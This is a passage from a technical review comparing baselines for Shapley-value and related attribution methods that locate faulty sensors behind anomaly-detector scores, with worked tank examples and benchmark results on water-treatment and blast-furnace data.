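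Matching also reduces this variability almost automatically. The attributions for an anomaly sum to its forecast minus the average forecast for the background set. Similar windows tend to produce similar forecasts, so this total is usually smaller with a matched background. If every background window were an exact copy of the input window, all the attributions would be zero, so they would not vary but would also give no information about which inputs affected the forecast.

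The attributions explain the forecast, not its error. In one example from the home, the network forecast 1.60 and the true value was 4.75. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger label an input a contributor if it moved the forecast away from the true value, and an offset if it moved the forecast closer. The unexpected reading of 4.75 is the fixed target, so it receives no attribution. The contributors show why the network forecast low consumption, which may be unrelated to why consumption was high.

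In this example, the month and other date features ranked highest with the random background, while consumption and weather ranked highest with the similar background. The date features may have dropped because similar windows often come from the same time of year, and an input that matches its baseline receives no attribution even if it matters. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger instead regard the date features as noise that their method filters out. Neither ranking could be checked, because the data had no known faults to compare it with.

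### Matching on the other sensors

One way to limit the distortion is to leave the sensor under investigation out of the search. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, do this for each sensor in turn. To explain sensor j, they find the K normal windows in which all the other sensors behaved most like they do now. They replace sensor j's trace with its trace from each of those windows and average the resulting drop in the score:

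φⱼ = (1/K) Σ [ f(W) − f(W with sensor j's trace from a matched window) ]

Here f is the detector, W is the observed window, and the sum runs over the K matched windows. The main experiments use K = 3.

A baseline taken from similar normal records works well when exactly one sensor is faulty and the others are enough to identify the plant's state. The search for the faulty sensor's baseline then uses only healthy readings, so it finds the true state. If the detector gives normal states a score of zero, replacing the faulty sensor's readings with this baseline removes the whole score. No other sensor can receive more than the whole score, so the faulty sensor ranks first or ties for first.

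With only two sensors, the attributions often tie. In the tank, with readings (9, 7), the search for sensor 2's baseline matches sensor 1's reading of 9 and finds the normal record (9, 9). The search for sensor 1's baseline matches sensor 2's false reading of 7 and finds (7, 7). Either replacement lowers the score from 2 to 0, so both sensors receive an attribution of 2. The detector measures only the disagreement between the readings, and each reading would be normal at some tank level.

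Adding a healthy third sensor breaks the tie. The readings are now (9, 7, 9), and the score, which is the sum of their squared distances from the mean, is 2.67.

| Sensor explained | Other readings | Matched record | Readings after replacement | New score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 (healthy) | 7 and 9 | (8, 8, 8) | (8, 7, 9) | 2 | 0.67 |
| Sensor 2 (faulty) | 9 and 9 | (9, 9, 9) | (9, 9, 9) | 0 | 2.67 |
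| Sensor 3 (healthy) | 9 and 7 | (8, 8, 8) | (9, 7, 8) | 2 | 0.67 |

The healthy sensors still receive some attribution, because the false 7 pulls their matched records down to 8 metres. If sensors 2 and 3 both falsely read 7, the matched records lie closer to the false readings than to sensor 1's, and sensor 1 receives 2.67 even though it is healthy.

Matching on the whole observation would also have put sensor 2 first here, with Shapley values of 0.44, 1.78 and 0.44. Leaving a sensor out of the search makes a difference when that sensor strongly affects which normal records are matched. Suppose the machine with the stuck sensor has a third sensor that normally agrees with sensor 2. The machine is idle, and the stuck sensor reads 5 while the other two read 0. Matching on the whole observation gives all three sensors a Shapley value of 2.78, while matching on the other sensors gives 8.33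 to the stuck sensor and 3.33 to each healthy one.

#### Searching in a compressed space

A window of 50 readings from each of 51 sensors contains 2,550 numbers, and random fluctuations in many of them can hide a real similarity between windows. Mishra and colleagues therefore compress each window before the search. One version uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that represents each window as a distribution over eight numbers. The other uses UMAP, a method that reduces each window to ten numbers and is designed to keep neighbouring windows close together.

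The missing sensor is also a problem for compression. The formula requires compressing a window without sensor j, but Mishra and colleagues define both methods for complete windows and do not specify what replaces the missing readings. If sensor j's observed readings stay in the window, a fault can still influence the search. An appendix instead describes the search as matching on the "non-anomalous sensors", which an operator would have to identify in advance.

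#### The bound on the gap

Mishra and colleagues call their attribution *conditional*, because the replacement trace depends on the other sensors. A *marginal* attribution draws the trace from all normal windows, whatever the other sensors read. They prove a limit on the difference between the two:

|conditional − marginal| ≤ L × W₁

L is the most the score can change per unit change in sensor j's trace. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of replacement traces, which is the average distance that probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. When sensor j is independent of the others, the two distributions are the same and so are the attributions.

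In the two-sensor tank, suppose normal levels are spread evenly from 0 to 10 metres. Faulty sensor 2 then has a conditional attribution of 2 and a marginal attribution of −10.2. With L = 9 and W₁ = 4.1, the bound allows a difference of 36.9, about three times the actual 12.2. The bound limits how far apart the two attributions can be, but it doesn't show which is right. Mishra and colleagues describe the gap as the marginal method's error, and so assume that the conditional attribution is correct. For sensor 1, however, the conditional attribution depends on the false reading of 7, the situation Takeishi and Kawahara warned about.

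### Results on the water-treatment data

Mishra and colleagues tested the method on SWaT, the water-treatment data that Franco de la Peña and colleagues used for ShaTS. Their main measure is top-3 recall, the share of an attack's true targets that rank among the top three sensors and actuators, averaged over the attacks.

| Method | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| matched windows, VAE search | 0.537 | 0.601 | 0.694 |
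| matched windows, UMAP search | 0.481 | 0.523 | 0.638 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.513 | 0.601 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.138 |
| random ranking of 51 sensors and actuators (calculated) | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.196 |

KernelSHAP did no better than a random ranking, so beating it is only weak evidence that a method works. It was also close to chance on the other benchmark, which uses ten metrics from a distributed computing system. Its top-3 recall there was 0.311, and a random ranking would average 0.300. ShaTS is a more informative comparison, with a top-3 recall of 0.915 on that benchmark, compared with 0.948 for the VAE search and 0.956 for the UMAP search.

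The water-treatment figures are averages over 36 attacks, so the VAE search's lead over ShaTS amounts to about five attacks and the UMAP search's lead to about three. In the main results, where the detector is a VAE, the VAE search led ShaTS by 0.144. It still led by 0.083 to 0.093 with four other types of neural network as the detector.

Using more neighbours raised top-3 recall modestly. With the VAE search, recall rose from 0.472 with one neighbour to 0.537 with three and 0.550 with ten, then stayed at 0.550 up to 50. With the UMAP search, it rose from 0.468 to 0.511 over the same range. Mishra and colleagues did not test a background of all normal windows, which would have shown how much recall depends on choosing similar ones.

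Window length mattered more. The VAE search scored 0.592 with windows of five readings, 0.537 with 50 and 0.287 with 200 or 500. The UMAP search scored highest with ten readings, at 0.564, and fell to 0.425 with 500. Longer windows contain more numbers to match, which may make close neighbours harder to find, but changing the window length also changes the detector's input. Mishra and colleagues chose 50 readings as a compromise. That length scored best on a combined measure of how early the true targets entered the top three and how consistently they stayed there.

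Each version scored zero at top 3 on 14 of the 36 attacks, and both scored zero on ten of the same attacks: 3, 4, 13, 14, 17, 19, 29, 35, 36 and 37. Both still scored zero on five of these (4, 13, 14, 29 and 36) with a list of ten sensors. On eight other attacks, only one version found any target in its top 3: the VAE search found the target of attacks 1, 16, 28 and 33, and the UMAP search found some of the targets of attacks 23, 24, 26 and 30.

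Mishra and colleagues do not analyse the failures. Some attacks may barely affect the anomaly score, which would leave nothing to attribute. Franco de la Peña and colleagues trained their detector on labelled attacks, but it still missed 7 of the 28 attacks in the test data.

Attacks on several sensors at once are another likely cause, because each search then uses the other false readings. The fractional scores imply that at least 12 of the attacks had more than one target. The VAE search averaged 0.28 on these 12 and 0.67 on the other 24. The UMAP search averaged 0.44 and 0.50, so this explanation fits the VAE search much better.

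### One sensor at a time

Mishra and colleagues' formula does not give a Shapley value. It replaces one sensor's reading while all the others keep their observed readings, so it counts a sensor's effect only when that sensor switches last, instead of averaging over coalitions. The attributions therefore need not sum to the score. They sum to 4 in both tank examples, but the score is 2 with two sensors and 2.67 with three.

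ShaTS does estimate Shapley values, by averaging over coalitions with a fixed background set. The two methods being compared therefore differ in both the baseline and the rule for dividing the score, and either difference could explain the higher recall.

The earlier test by Blum and colleagues, with two sensors correlated at 0.8, shows that the rule can matter by itself. The full Shapley value eventually attributed the anomaly to the healthy sensor, but a single term of its formula did not. That term measures the effect of switching a sensor first, whereas Mishra and colleagues keep the effect of switching it last, which was the misleading term in this test. If both sensors would otherwise read their averages, the term for switching last grows 64% (0.8²) as fast for the healthy sensor as for the faulty one. At a correlation near 1, the two sensors would almost tie, like those in the tank.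 Dropping the average over coalitions may therefore help or harm, depending on which term remains.

The running times leave some doubt about what the experiments computed. With 51 sensors and three neighbours, the formula needs only 154 runs of the detector, including one for the observed window. Yet explaining a window took about 22 seconds, almost exactly as long as with ShaTS. The search for neighbours may take up much of that time, or the experiments may have computed an attribution for every reading, which needs 50 times as many replacements.

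A direct test would keep the formula and change only the baseline. Mishra and colleagues compare matched windows with randomly chosen normal windows, but they present the result as heatmaps, without recall figures for all 36 attacks. The attributions spread over several wrong sensors with random windows but concentrate on the correct one with matched windows. This agrees with the argument for matching, but it shows only that matching can help. Mishra and colleagues released their code, so other researchers could run the full comparison.

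### A blast furnace

Mishra and colleagues also applied the method to a working blast furnace with the engineering company Paul Wurth, where one of them works. More than 100 sensors measured temperatures, pressures and gas composition, and the data contained two million observations. A furnace's thermal and chemical cycles last for hours, so finding a fault late can waste material and energy. The team worked with experts to choose a window length that matched the time reactions and materials take in the furnace.

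Mishra and colleagues tested the method on past anomalies that experts had annotated and on faults they inserted. The inserted faults were spikes, constant offsets, noise, slow drifts, readings clipped at a limit and signals that dropped to zero. Some affected single sensors and others affected correlated groups. They report that the method consistently found the altered sensors, and that engineers confirmed it had identified the correct sensor group in nearly all the anomalies they evaluated.

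Neither result comes with counts or a comparison with another baseline, and the data are confidential. Altering a single sensor among more than 100 is also the easiest case for matching records on the other sensors, because all their readings are genuine. However, the inserted offsets and dropouts lasted for the whole window, so a baseline fixed at the window's first reading would have failed on them.

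### What the store contains

A search always returns the nearest records, even if none is close. Suppose the tank's stored records come from a dry season in which the level never rose above 6 metres. The level is now 9 metres, which sensor 1 reads correctly, but sensor 2 reads 7. The nearest record is (6, 6), so the healthy sensor receives an attribution of 3 and the faulty one −1. Clustering, as Sipple and Youssef propose, keeps rare regimes represented among the baselines, but only if the stored records include them. Their method assumes that the training data represent the conditions in which the detector will run.

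An engineer can compare the distance to the nearest normal record with the usual distances between normal records. A large distance can mean that the plant is in a new regime, but a fault also increases the distance. To help separate the two causes, the engineer can repeat the search, leaving out one sensor at a time. If the distance becomes normal when one sensor is left out, that sensor may be faulty. If the distance stays large whichever sensor is left out, the plant may be in a new regime, or several sensors may be faulty.

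Undetected faults in the store are a more serious problem for a nearest-neighbour search than for a random background set. When 12% of the tank's background records contained the same fault as the observation, the faulty sensor lost little of its attribution, but a nearest-neighbour search would select exactly those records. If the store contains k earlier occurrences of (9, 7), they fill the whole background set, and both sensors receive zero attribution. Screening the store by anomaly score removes such records only if the detector flags them, and the detector may have learned to treat a fault as normal if it recurred in the training data.

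## Baselines computed separately for each set of missing sensors

A nearest-normal search usually finds one set of records for each observation and uses it in every coalition. Takeishi and Kawahara argue that a good replacement also depends on which readings are in the coalition. They note that Giurgiu and Schumann's background adapts to the anomaly but stays the same whichever features are missing.

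In the tank, sensor 1 correctly reads 9 metres and sensor 2 falsely reads 7. When one sensor is missing, the replacement that fits is the other sensor's reading, which is 9 for sensor 2 and 7 for sensor 1. No normal record can supply both values, because a record of (7, 9) would itself be abnormal. The fixed baseline (5, 5) gives the composites (9, 5) and (5, 7), which score 8 and 2 only because the observed and substituted readings disagree. Mishra and colleagues avoid this by searching for a replacement separately for each sensor, but they remove only one sensor at a time, and a Shapley value requires replacements for every coalition.

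### Expected scores under probabilistic PCA

One way to fill in the missing readings is to average the score over everything they might plausibly have been, given the readings in the coalition. Takeishi worked this out exactly for PCA. He decided against retraining the model for each coalition, partly because it is unclear how many components to keep when only a few features remain. He used *probabilistic PCA* instead, which treats each record as a combination of a few hidden Gaussian variables plus independent noise of variance σ². The readings then have a joint Gaussian distribution with covariance

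C = WWᵀ + σ²I

where the columns of W are the principal components. Write S for the coalition and M for the missing sensors, and subtract each sensor's mean from its readings. Given the kept readings x_S, the missing ones are Gaussian with mean m and covariance V:

m = C_MS C_SS⁻¹ x_S

V = C_MM − C_MS C_SS⁻¹ C_SM

The subscripts pick out blocks of the covariance matrix. The mean m is the best linear prediction of the missing readings from the kept ones, and V measures how uncertain that prediction is. Since the PCA error is quadratic, its expected value needs only m and V. Grouping the terms of Takeishi's formula gives

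v(S) = (1/d) × [ e(x_S, m) + tr((I − B_MM) V) ]

where B is the matrix that turns an observation into its reconstruction and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term is the score of a composite that fills the gaps with predicted values. The second is the error to be expected from normal variation around the prediction, and it does not depend on the current readings. Dividing by d rescales every attribution equally, so the tank example below leaves it out.

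Suppose the tank's normal levels have a mean of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 3, and each sensor adds noise of about 0.1 metres. A reading of 9 from sensor 1 then predicts 8.996 for sensor 2, and a reading of 7 from sensor 2 predicts 6.998 for sensor 1. The expected score is about 0.01 when either or both sensors are missing, and 2 when both are present, so each sensor receives just under 1. The global-mean baseline of 5 gave 4 to the healthy sensor and −2 to the faulty one. Conditional filling avoids attributing the anomaly to the healthy sensor alone, but it does not identify the faulty one.

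Takeishi's test on cars used this value function with 8 components for 11 features. When he altered a feature by inserting its highest value, that feature had one of the three largest Shapley values in 80.1% of trials and one of the three largest raw errors in 60.5%. When he inserted the lowest value, the figures were 71.0% and 47.1%. He compared Shapley values only with raw errors, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from conditional filling and how much from averaging over coalitions. He left a comparison with KernelSHAP for later work.

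The formula is exact only for a Gaussian model and a quadratic score. Takeishi suggests extending it to mixtures of PCA models, which could represent several operating regimes, and approximating the conditional distribution for nonlinear detectors. This approximation is difficult because an autoencoder provides no formula for what one sensor should read given the others.

### The lowest score that the kept readings allow

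Takeishi and Kawahara, in work that first appeared in 2020, dropped the probability distribution and used the detector itself to choose the replacements. Their value function is the lowest anomaly score that can be reached near the observation while the readings in S stay fixed:

v(S) = min e(y), with y close to x and y_S = x_S

The *score-minimising baseline* replaces the missing readings with values that make the anomaly score as low as possible, while the kept readings stay fixed. If the resulting score is normal, the kept readings are not suspicious on their own, but if it is still high, they are inconsistent with each other. This baseline needs no training records once the detector exists, but it does need a score with usable gradients.

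How close y must be to x is hard to specify by hand, so in practice they minimise a penalised objective:

ℓ(y) = e(y) + (γ / |M|) × Σ dist(yᵢ, xᵢ)

The sum runs over the |M| missing sensors, and dist measures how far each replacement is from the observed reading. The value function is the score e at the minimum, without the penalty. A larger γ keeps the replacements closer to the observed readings. The following results are for the tank, with squared distance as dist.

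| γ | Score with only one sensor kept | Score with neither kept | Attribution of each sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 1.39 | 0.31 |

A heavy penalty leaves part of the anomaly in the baseline, so that part is not attributed to any sensor. Here it shrinks both attributions equally, so the ranking does not change. This may partly explain why Takeishi and Kawahara found that γ made so little difference. Raising it from 0.001 to 10 changed their measure of accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, by at most 0.06 on any of six data sets. They used 0.01 in their main experiments.

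With exact minimisation and no penalty, each sensor in the tank receives 1. Either reading alone is normal at some level, so switching a sensor first adds nothing, and switching it second adds the full 2. The tie is correct, because it is impossible to tell from two conflicting readings alone which one is false. The stuck-sensor example from the start of the report, with readings of (5, 0), also ends in a tie, at 2.5 each. Using the nearest normal record as the baseline had assigned 4 of those 5 units to the healthy sensor.

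#### From 2ᵈ minimisations to d + 1

A separate minimisation for each coalition soon becomes impractical, since even ten sensors have 1,024 coalitions. Takeishi and Kawahara therefore run only d + 1 of them and combine the results:

1. Minimise the penalised objective with every reading free to move, which gives a record x*(∅).
2. Fix each sensor's reading in turn and minimise over all the others, which gives d more records x*({i}).
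3. For any other coalition S, fill the missing readings with an average of the records already found.
4. Score the resulting composites for a random sample of coalitions and estimate the Shapley values by regression, as in KernelSHAP.

The average in step 3 is

z_M = [ x*(∅) + Σ x*({i}) ]_M / (|S| + 1)

where the sum runs over the sensors in S. When a coalition keeps only sensor 1 of the tank, for example, the shortcut fills sensor 2 with 8.5, halfway between the 9 that fits sensor 1 and the 8 found with both readings free. The composite (9, 8.5) scores 0.125 rather than 0. The same thing happens on the other side, so the tie survives.

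The table shows the effect of using separate baselines when a third sensor is added. In the first row, all three sensors measure the tank's level and the second is faulty. In the second row, the first sensor, which normally reads twice as much as each of the other two, is stuck. Each cell lists the attributions in sensor order, computed with a negligible penalty.

| Readings | Nearest normal record | Exact minimisation | Shortcut |
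|---|---|---|---|
| tank: 9, 7 (faulty), 9 | 0.44, 1.78, 0.44 | 0.56, 1.56, 0.56 | 0.52, 1.62, 0.52 |
| machine: 5 (stuck), 0, 0 | 2.78, 2.78, 2.78 | 4.44, 1.94, 1.94 | 4.30, 2.02, 2.02 |

In the machine, the stuck sensor's reading shifts the nearest normal record towards its own value, and using that record as the single baseline doesn't distinguish the three sensors. Minimising separately for each set of missing sensors includes the case where the stuck sensor is missing and the other two both read zero, which identifies the fault. In the tank, the nearest record already works well enough, and it distinguishes the faulty sensor slightly better than the separate baselines do.

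Takeishi and Kawahara timed the full version and the shortcut with four detectors. On data with six features, the shortcut reduced the average time per explanation from 24–52 seconds to 5–13 seconds, about a fourfold reduction. With nine features, the time fell from 278–1,070 seconds to 7–18 seconds, a 27- to 58-fold reduction. The two versions had similar accuracy. The full version was infeasible on larger data sets, so we can only extrapolate how well the shortcut works with dozens of sensors.

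#### Low scores are not always real states

The minimisation relies only on the detector's score to determine what is normal. For the electric heater, the detector has learned that power equals current squared. When the power meter reads 90 watts instead of 100, the minimiser can set the current to 9.49 amperes, which gives a score of zero. The two instruments therefore tie at 50 each. The heater's past records show that it only ever draws 0 or 10 amperes, which the detector's score does not take into account, so a search through those records would have identified the power meter as the source of the anomaly.

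A neural network may have worse gaps, because its training gives normal records low scores but does not guarantee high scores everywhere else. A minimiser could therefore find an unrealistic input with a low anomaly score, although the penalty limits how far the search can move. Gradient methods also stop at a local minimum, so a different starting point could produce a different baseline.

### Using the correction itself as the explanation

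If lowering the anomaly score reveals how the readings should change, the change could serve as the explanation without any Shapley calculation. Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, propose this for models that predict one quantity y, such as a building's energy use, from several inputs x. Given an observation that the model f predicts badly, they look for the correction δ to the inputs that minimises

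[y − f(x + δ)]² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) ‖δ‖² + ν Σ |δᵢ|

The first term rewards a better prediction, where σ² measures the model's usual error under similar conditions. The second keeps the correction small, and the third sets many of its entries to exactly zero, which shortens the explanation. The correction δᵢ is the attribution of input i. Idé and colleagues describe it as the deviation "measured horizontally", because it is how far the input would have to move to bring the observation back to the model's curve.

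The method only needs to query f. Where f has no usable gradient, the method samples points around the current input and fits a linear model to the results. In one application, it explained a month of hourly energy use in an Indian office building from 12 inputs. For one anomalous day, 19 October 2017, the method assigned the correction to the time of day and to the inputs that mark Saturdays and Sundays. The building was working properly, but that Thursday was a national holiday and the model had no holiday calendar.

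Takeishi and Kawahara note that this resembles their own first step, in which all readings are free to move. For a PCA reconstruction error with a light squared penalty, that step moves the observation to its reconstruction, so the correction is the raw error with its sign reversed. For the stuck sensor, the correction is −1 for the faulty reading and 2 for the healthy one. Using the correction directly therefore brings back the problem that Shapley values were meant to avoid, at least for this detector. Takeishi and Kawahara instead repeat the minimisation with different readings fixed.

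In Idé and colleagues' regression setting, the observed y also stays fixed. If a model predicts sensor 2 of the tank from sensor 1, the only possible correction is to lower sensor 1 from 9 to 7, so the explanation assigns all the blame to the healthy sensor. It would blame sensor 2 if the model instead predicted sensor 1 from sensor 2. The approach suits problems where the analyst trusts y and suspects the inputs or the model.

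#### The case against Shapley values for anomalies

Idé and colleagues think Shapley values are unsuited to explaining anomalies because they explain the prediction f(x), while an operator wants to know why the prediction differs from the observed value y. In *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, Idé and Abe (2023) call a method *deviation-agnostic* if its attributions stay the same when y changes, and prove that Shapley values have this property even when applied to f(x) − y. The same y is subtracted from the value of every coalition, so it cancels when the Shapley formula subtracts one coalition's value from another's. Shapley values of f(x) − y therefore cannot distinguish an observation above the prediction from one below it.

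The theorem holds for the signed difference but not for a squared error. Expanding (f(x) − y)² gives

φᵢ(squared error) = φᵢ(f²) − 2y × φᵢ(f)

which changes with y whenever input i affects the prediction. The forecasts for the tank showed this effect, when sensor 2's attribution changed sign with the target. The criticism applies to Noorchenarboo and Grolinger's explanations of energy forecasts, and to Antwarg and colleagues' explanations of reconstructed values, but not to methods that explain the size of the error.

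Idé and colleagues' other objections to Shapley values are stronger. Computing the values requires training data to fill in the missing inputs, and an operator who bought the model from a supplier may have none. In a test on house prices with 13 inputs, exact Shapley values took about an hour to compute for each observation, compared with several seconds for the correction, though sampling coalitions would have reduced the difference. The three largest Shapley values also varied by about 35% when the researchers resampled the data.

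In *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023), Idé and Abe add that the older methods depend, explicitly or implicitly, on an arbitrary reference point. For Shapley values, the reference point is the overall distribution of the data. For their own method, it is the nearby input that best accounts for y. Their method still requires choosing λ and ν, which set the penalties that determine how far the correction can go and how many inputs share it. These penalties partly fill the role that a baseline has in other methods. Idé and colleagues set ν by hand to suit the application.

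### The dispute over marginal and conditional filling

Takeishi's value function is conditional, meaning that the replacements for missing inputs depend on the kept inputs. Marginal value functions draw the replacements from the whole data set, as an ordinary background set does. Researchers have long argued about which kind to use for Shapley values in general. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then computed the marginal one as an approximation that holds when the inputs are independent. Several researchers later tried to improve the approximation.

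*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that these improvements make SHAP worse because the marginal version was already right. Its main example is a model with two binary inputs that returns the first and ignores the second. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and 0 and 1 are equally common. The observation is (1, 1).

| Inputs kept | Conditional value | Marginal value |
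|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| input 1 | 1 | 1 |
| input 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional version gives each input 0.25, although the second has no effect on the output. The marginal version gives 0.5 and 0.

Their argument is causal. They distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers that enter the algorithm. Someone who changes one of those numbers leaves the others as they were, so the effect of setting some inputs is an average over the unchanged distribution of the rest. In the notation of causal inference,

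E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_M)]

where *do* marks a value that someone sets rather than observes. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Computing it requires no knowledge of how the features influence one another in the world.

Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations with linear models. They defined the correct attribution of an input as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. Marginal Shapley values came closer to these attributions than conditional ones did. This result shows that the software computes marginal values well, but it cannot show that they are the right attributions.

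According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, Aas, Jullum and Løland object that marginal filling evaluates a model at points that real data never reach, which can produce implausibly large attributions for strongly correlated features. The heater's composite of full current and no heat was an extreme example. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a catch-22 because marginal filling creates unrealistic inputs, while conditional filling requires another model of how the features are related. They also note that some researchers welcome credit for an input the model doesn't use directly, since it can reveal that the model relies on that feature indirectly.

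#### Explaining the model or the world

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each side is right for different uses. A rejected loan applicant wants to know how the bank's model works, so inputs that the model ignores should get no credit. In a test on loan data, the researchers replaced each applicant's features with average values, in the order given by the Shapley values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because the model was linear and the marginal ranking starts with the features whose replacement changes the model's output most.

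Their second case is a search for genes that affect a drug's action. They used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They explained a sparse linear model, which tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group. They found more of the 40 genes with conditional Shapley values than with marginal ones, because conditional values spread the credit across each group. Marginal values could give a similar benefit when the model itself spread its weights across correlated genes.

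Finding a broken sensor is like the gene search because the operator cares about the plant, not the detector. Conditional filling can even help by crediting an input that the detector ignores. Suppose the tank has a third, healthy sensor reading 9, but the detector still compares only the first two. All three sensors have small, equal noise, so the best prediction of a missing reading is the average of the readings present.

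| Value function | Sensor 1 (healthy) | Sensor 2 (faulty) | Sensor 3 (healthy, ignored by the detector) |
|---|---|---|---|
| marginal, all records at a level of 5 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| lowest score, no penalty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| conditional | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

The third sensor receives a small, unwarranted share, but its reading also breaks the tie in the right direction. The gain comes from the coalition of sensors 2 and 3, whose readings of 7 and 9 predict 8 for sensor 1, which already disagrees with the false 7. The score-minimising baseline avoids impossible composites and gives no credit to inputs the detector ignores, but it also cannot use the information in those inputs.

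That prediction of 8 also shows the weakness of conditional filling. The sensors have noise of about 0.1 metres, so no normal record contains readings of both 7 and 9. The Gaussian formula predicts the midpoint only because of its mathematical form. A distribution that allowed for occasional large errors might predict something near 7 or near 9, and the training data cannot show which is better. Takeishi and Kawahara raise this objection to conditional distributions at an anomaly, and they cite Takeishi's earlier method as an example. The objection applies whenever the coalition contains a false reading, which is true of half of all coalitions even if only one sensor is faulty.

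The causal argument fits a sensor fault well. As in Janzing and colleagues' scenario, a stuck sensor changes one number on its way to the detector without affecting the other sensors, whose readings still reflect the plant's present state. The argument justifies changing inputs independently of each other, but not drawing them from every level the tank has ever had. A marginal value function restricted to records from the current regime would be equally consistent with it.

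Process faults are different, because a blocked valve changes the flow and pressure downstream. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, point out that the marginal version of Shapley values is a special case of the interventional version, and that the two differ when features affect each other. An engineer who knows those effects can include them in the calculation. Takeishi and Kawahara mention work by Budhathoki and colleagues that computes Shapley values for anomaly scores from a known causal model of the system. Few plants have a complete model of this kind.

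Two later proposals try to combine the positions. Taufiq and colleagues keep the interventional definition but restrict it to inputs near the real data, which removes composites such as the heater's. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the Shapley value so one calculation covers both the model's behaviour and the dependence between features. For the tank, such a split should show that sensor 3's 0.08 comes entirely from its correlation with the other sensors.

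### Replacements from generative models

Conditional filling for complex data needs a model that can produce realistic values for any set of gaps. Image researchers had such models early. Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, removed regions of an image with an inpainter, a network that fills in missing parts of a picture, instead of greying them out or blurring them. The filled images looked more plausible, and the explanations located objects more accurately.

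Julian Tritscher and colleagues applied the idea to anomaly detectors in *Generative Inpainting for Shapley-Value-Based Anomaly Explanation* (2024). Their group, the Data Science Chair at the University of Würzburg, says the method uses diffusion models to adapt existing explanations to anomaly detection. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic records in many small steps. Inpainting keeps the known values fixed while the model generates the others. The published code works with CIDDS-001, a network traffic dataset for testing intrusion detectors.

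Takeishi and Kawahara's objection still applies to a generator trained on normal records. If the coalition contains a false reading, the generator has to complete a record unlike any in its training data. In the case of two sensors reading 9 and 7, even a perfect generator would fill in 9 for the missing sensor when given the 9, and 7 when given the 7, so the two sensors would again tie.

#### GRAIL

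*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent study of generated replacements, explains classifiers rather than anomaly scores. It divides a time series into regions that an expert would recognise, such as the waves of a heartbeat, and describes each region by a few features, such as its level and peak. To remove a feature, it draws a new value for it, by default from normal examples, and uses a Gaussian process to generate a new curve with that value. The curve joins the readings on either side, which avoids the jumps that a constant baseline creates. The players are the features, grouped by region, and the attributions are Owen values, a version of Shapley values for grouped players.

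Menadjiev and colleagues measured *faithfulness*, the rank correlation between the players' attributions and the changes in the classifier's output when each player was removed. They ran the test twice, once removing players with their own generator and once with a cruder replacement made without regard to realism. The table compares GRAIL, using regions supplied in advance, with the best competing method on three of the six data sets.

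| Data | GRAIL, generated removal | Best competitor | GRAIL, crude removal | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| synthetic series | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 |
| heartbeats | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| industrial sensor (FordA) | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 |

GRAIL led on all six data sets under generated removal and on none under crude removal. Menadjiev and colleagues call this problem teaching to the test, because each method does best when the test removes evidence the same way the method does. They argue that GRAIL holds up under both tests on real heartbeats. On that data it stays close to the two competitors they single out, but several older methods beat it under crude removal.

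Menadjiev and colleagues also compared marginal and conditional draws and found no difference in the attributions of whole regions. This does not settle the dispute, because their conditional draws depend on other features of the same region, and none remain when the whole region is missing. The choice among several reference groups, such as normal examples or examples of the patient's own class, also barely affected faithfulness. They conclude that the reference determines what an explanation means, and that faithfulness scores are not a basis for choosing it.

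The generator's uncertainty estimates were inaccurate. If they were accurate, a tenth of real values would fall in each tenth of its predicted range. The largest gap between the actual and ideal cumulative shares was between 0.23 and 0.40, where 0 is perfect. The errors were worst on the data where the attributions scored best, so a good faithfulness score is weak evidence that the replacements are realistic. Each heartbeat took 17.9 seconds to explain. A network trained to imitate the attributions was about a thousand times faster, but its faithfulness on heartbeats was 0.556, against 0.872 for the full method in the same comparison.

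The main obstacle to using GRAIL in a plant is that it generates each channel from that channel's own readings. It could smoothly fill a gap in one sensor's history. But if a sensor's whole trace were missing, GRAIL would not use the other sensors to estimate it, so it could replace the tank's missing reading with a realistic curve at the wrong level.

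## Tests of baselines against known faults

Worked examples can show why one baseline should beat another, but confirming that it does requires a test on records with a known fault. Researchers usually create such records by altering normal data or by staging attacks on a test plant. Few of these tests change only the baseline.

### Altered records from six data sets

Takeishi and Kawahara's 2023 benchmark is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. It uses six public data sets with between 6 and 274 features, covering subjects such as thyroid disease, network intrusions and the shapes of molecules. Takeishi and Kawahara trained four detectors on the normal records of each data set. Two used a variational autoencoder, one scoring records by reconstruction error and the other by a bound on the likelihood. The other two were a Gaussian mixture and a combination of a mixture with an autoencoder.

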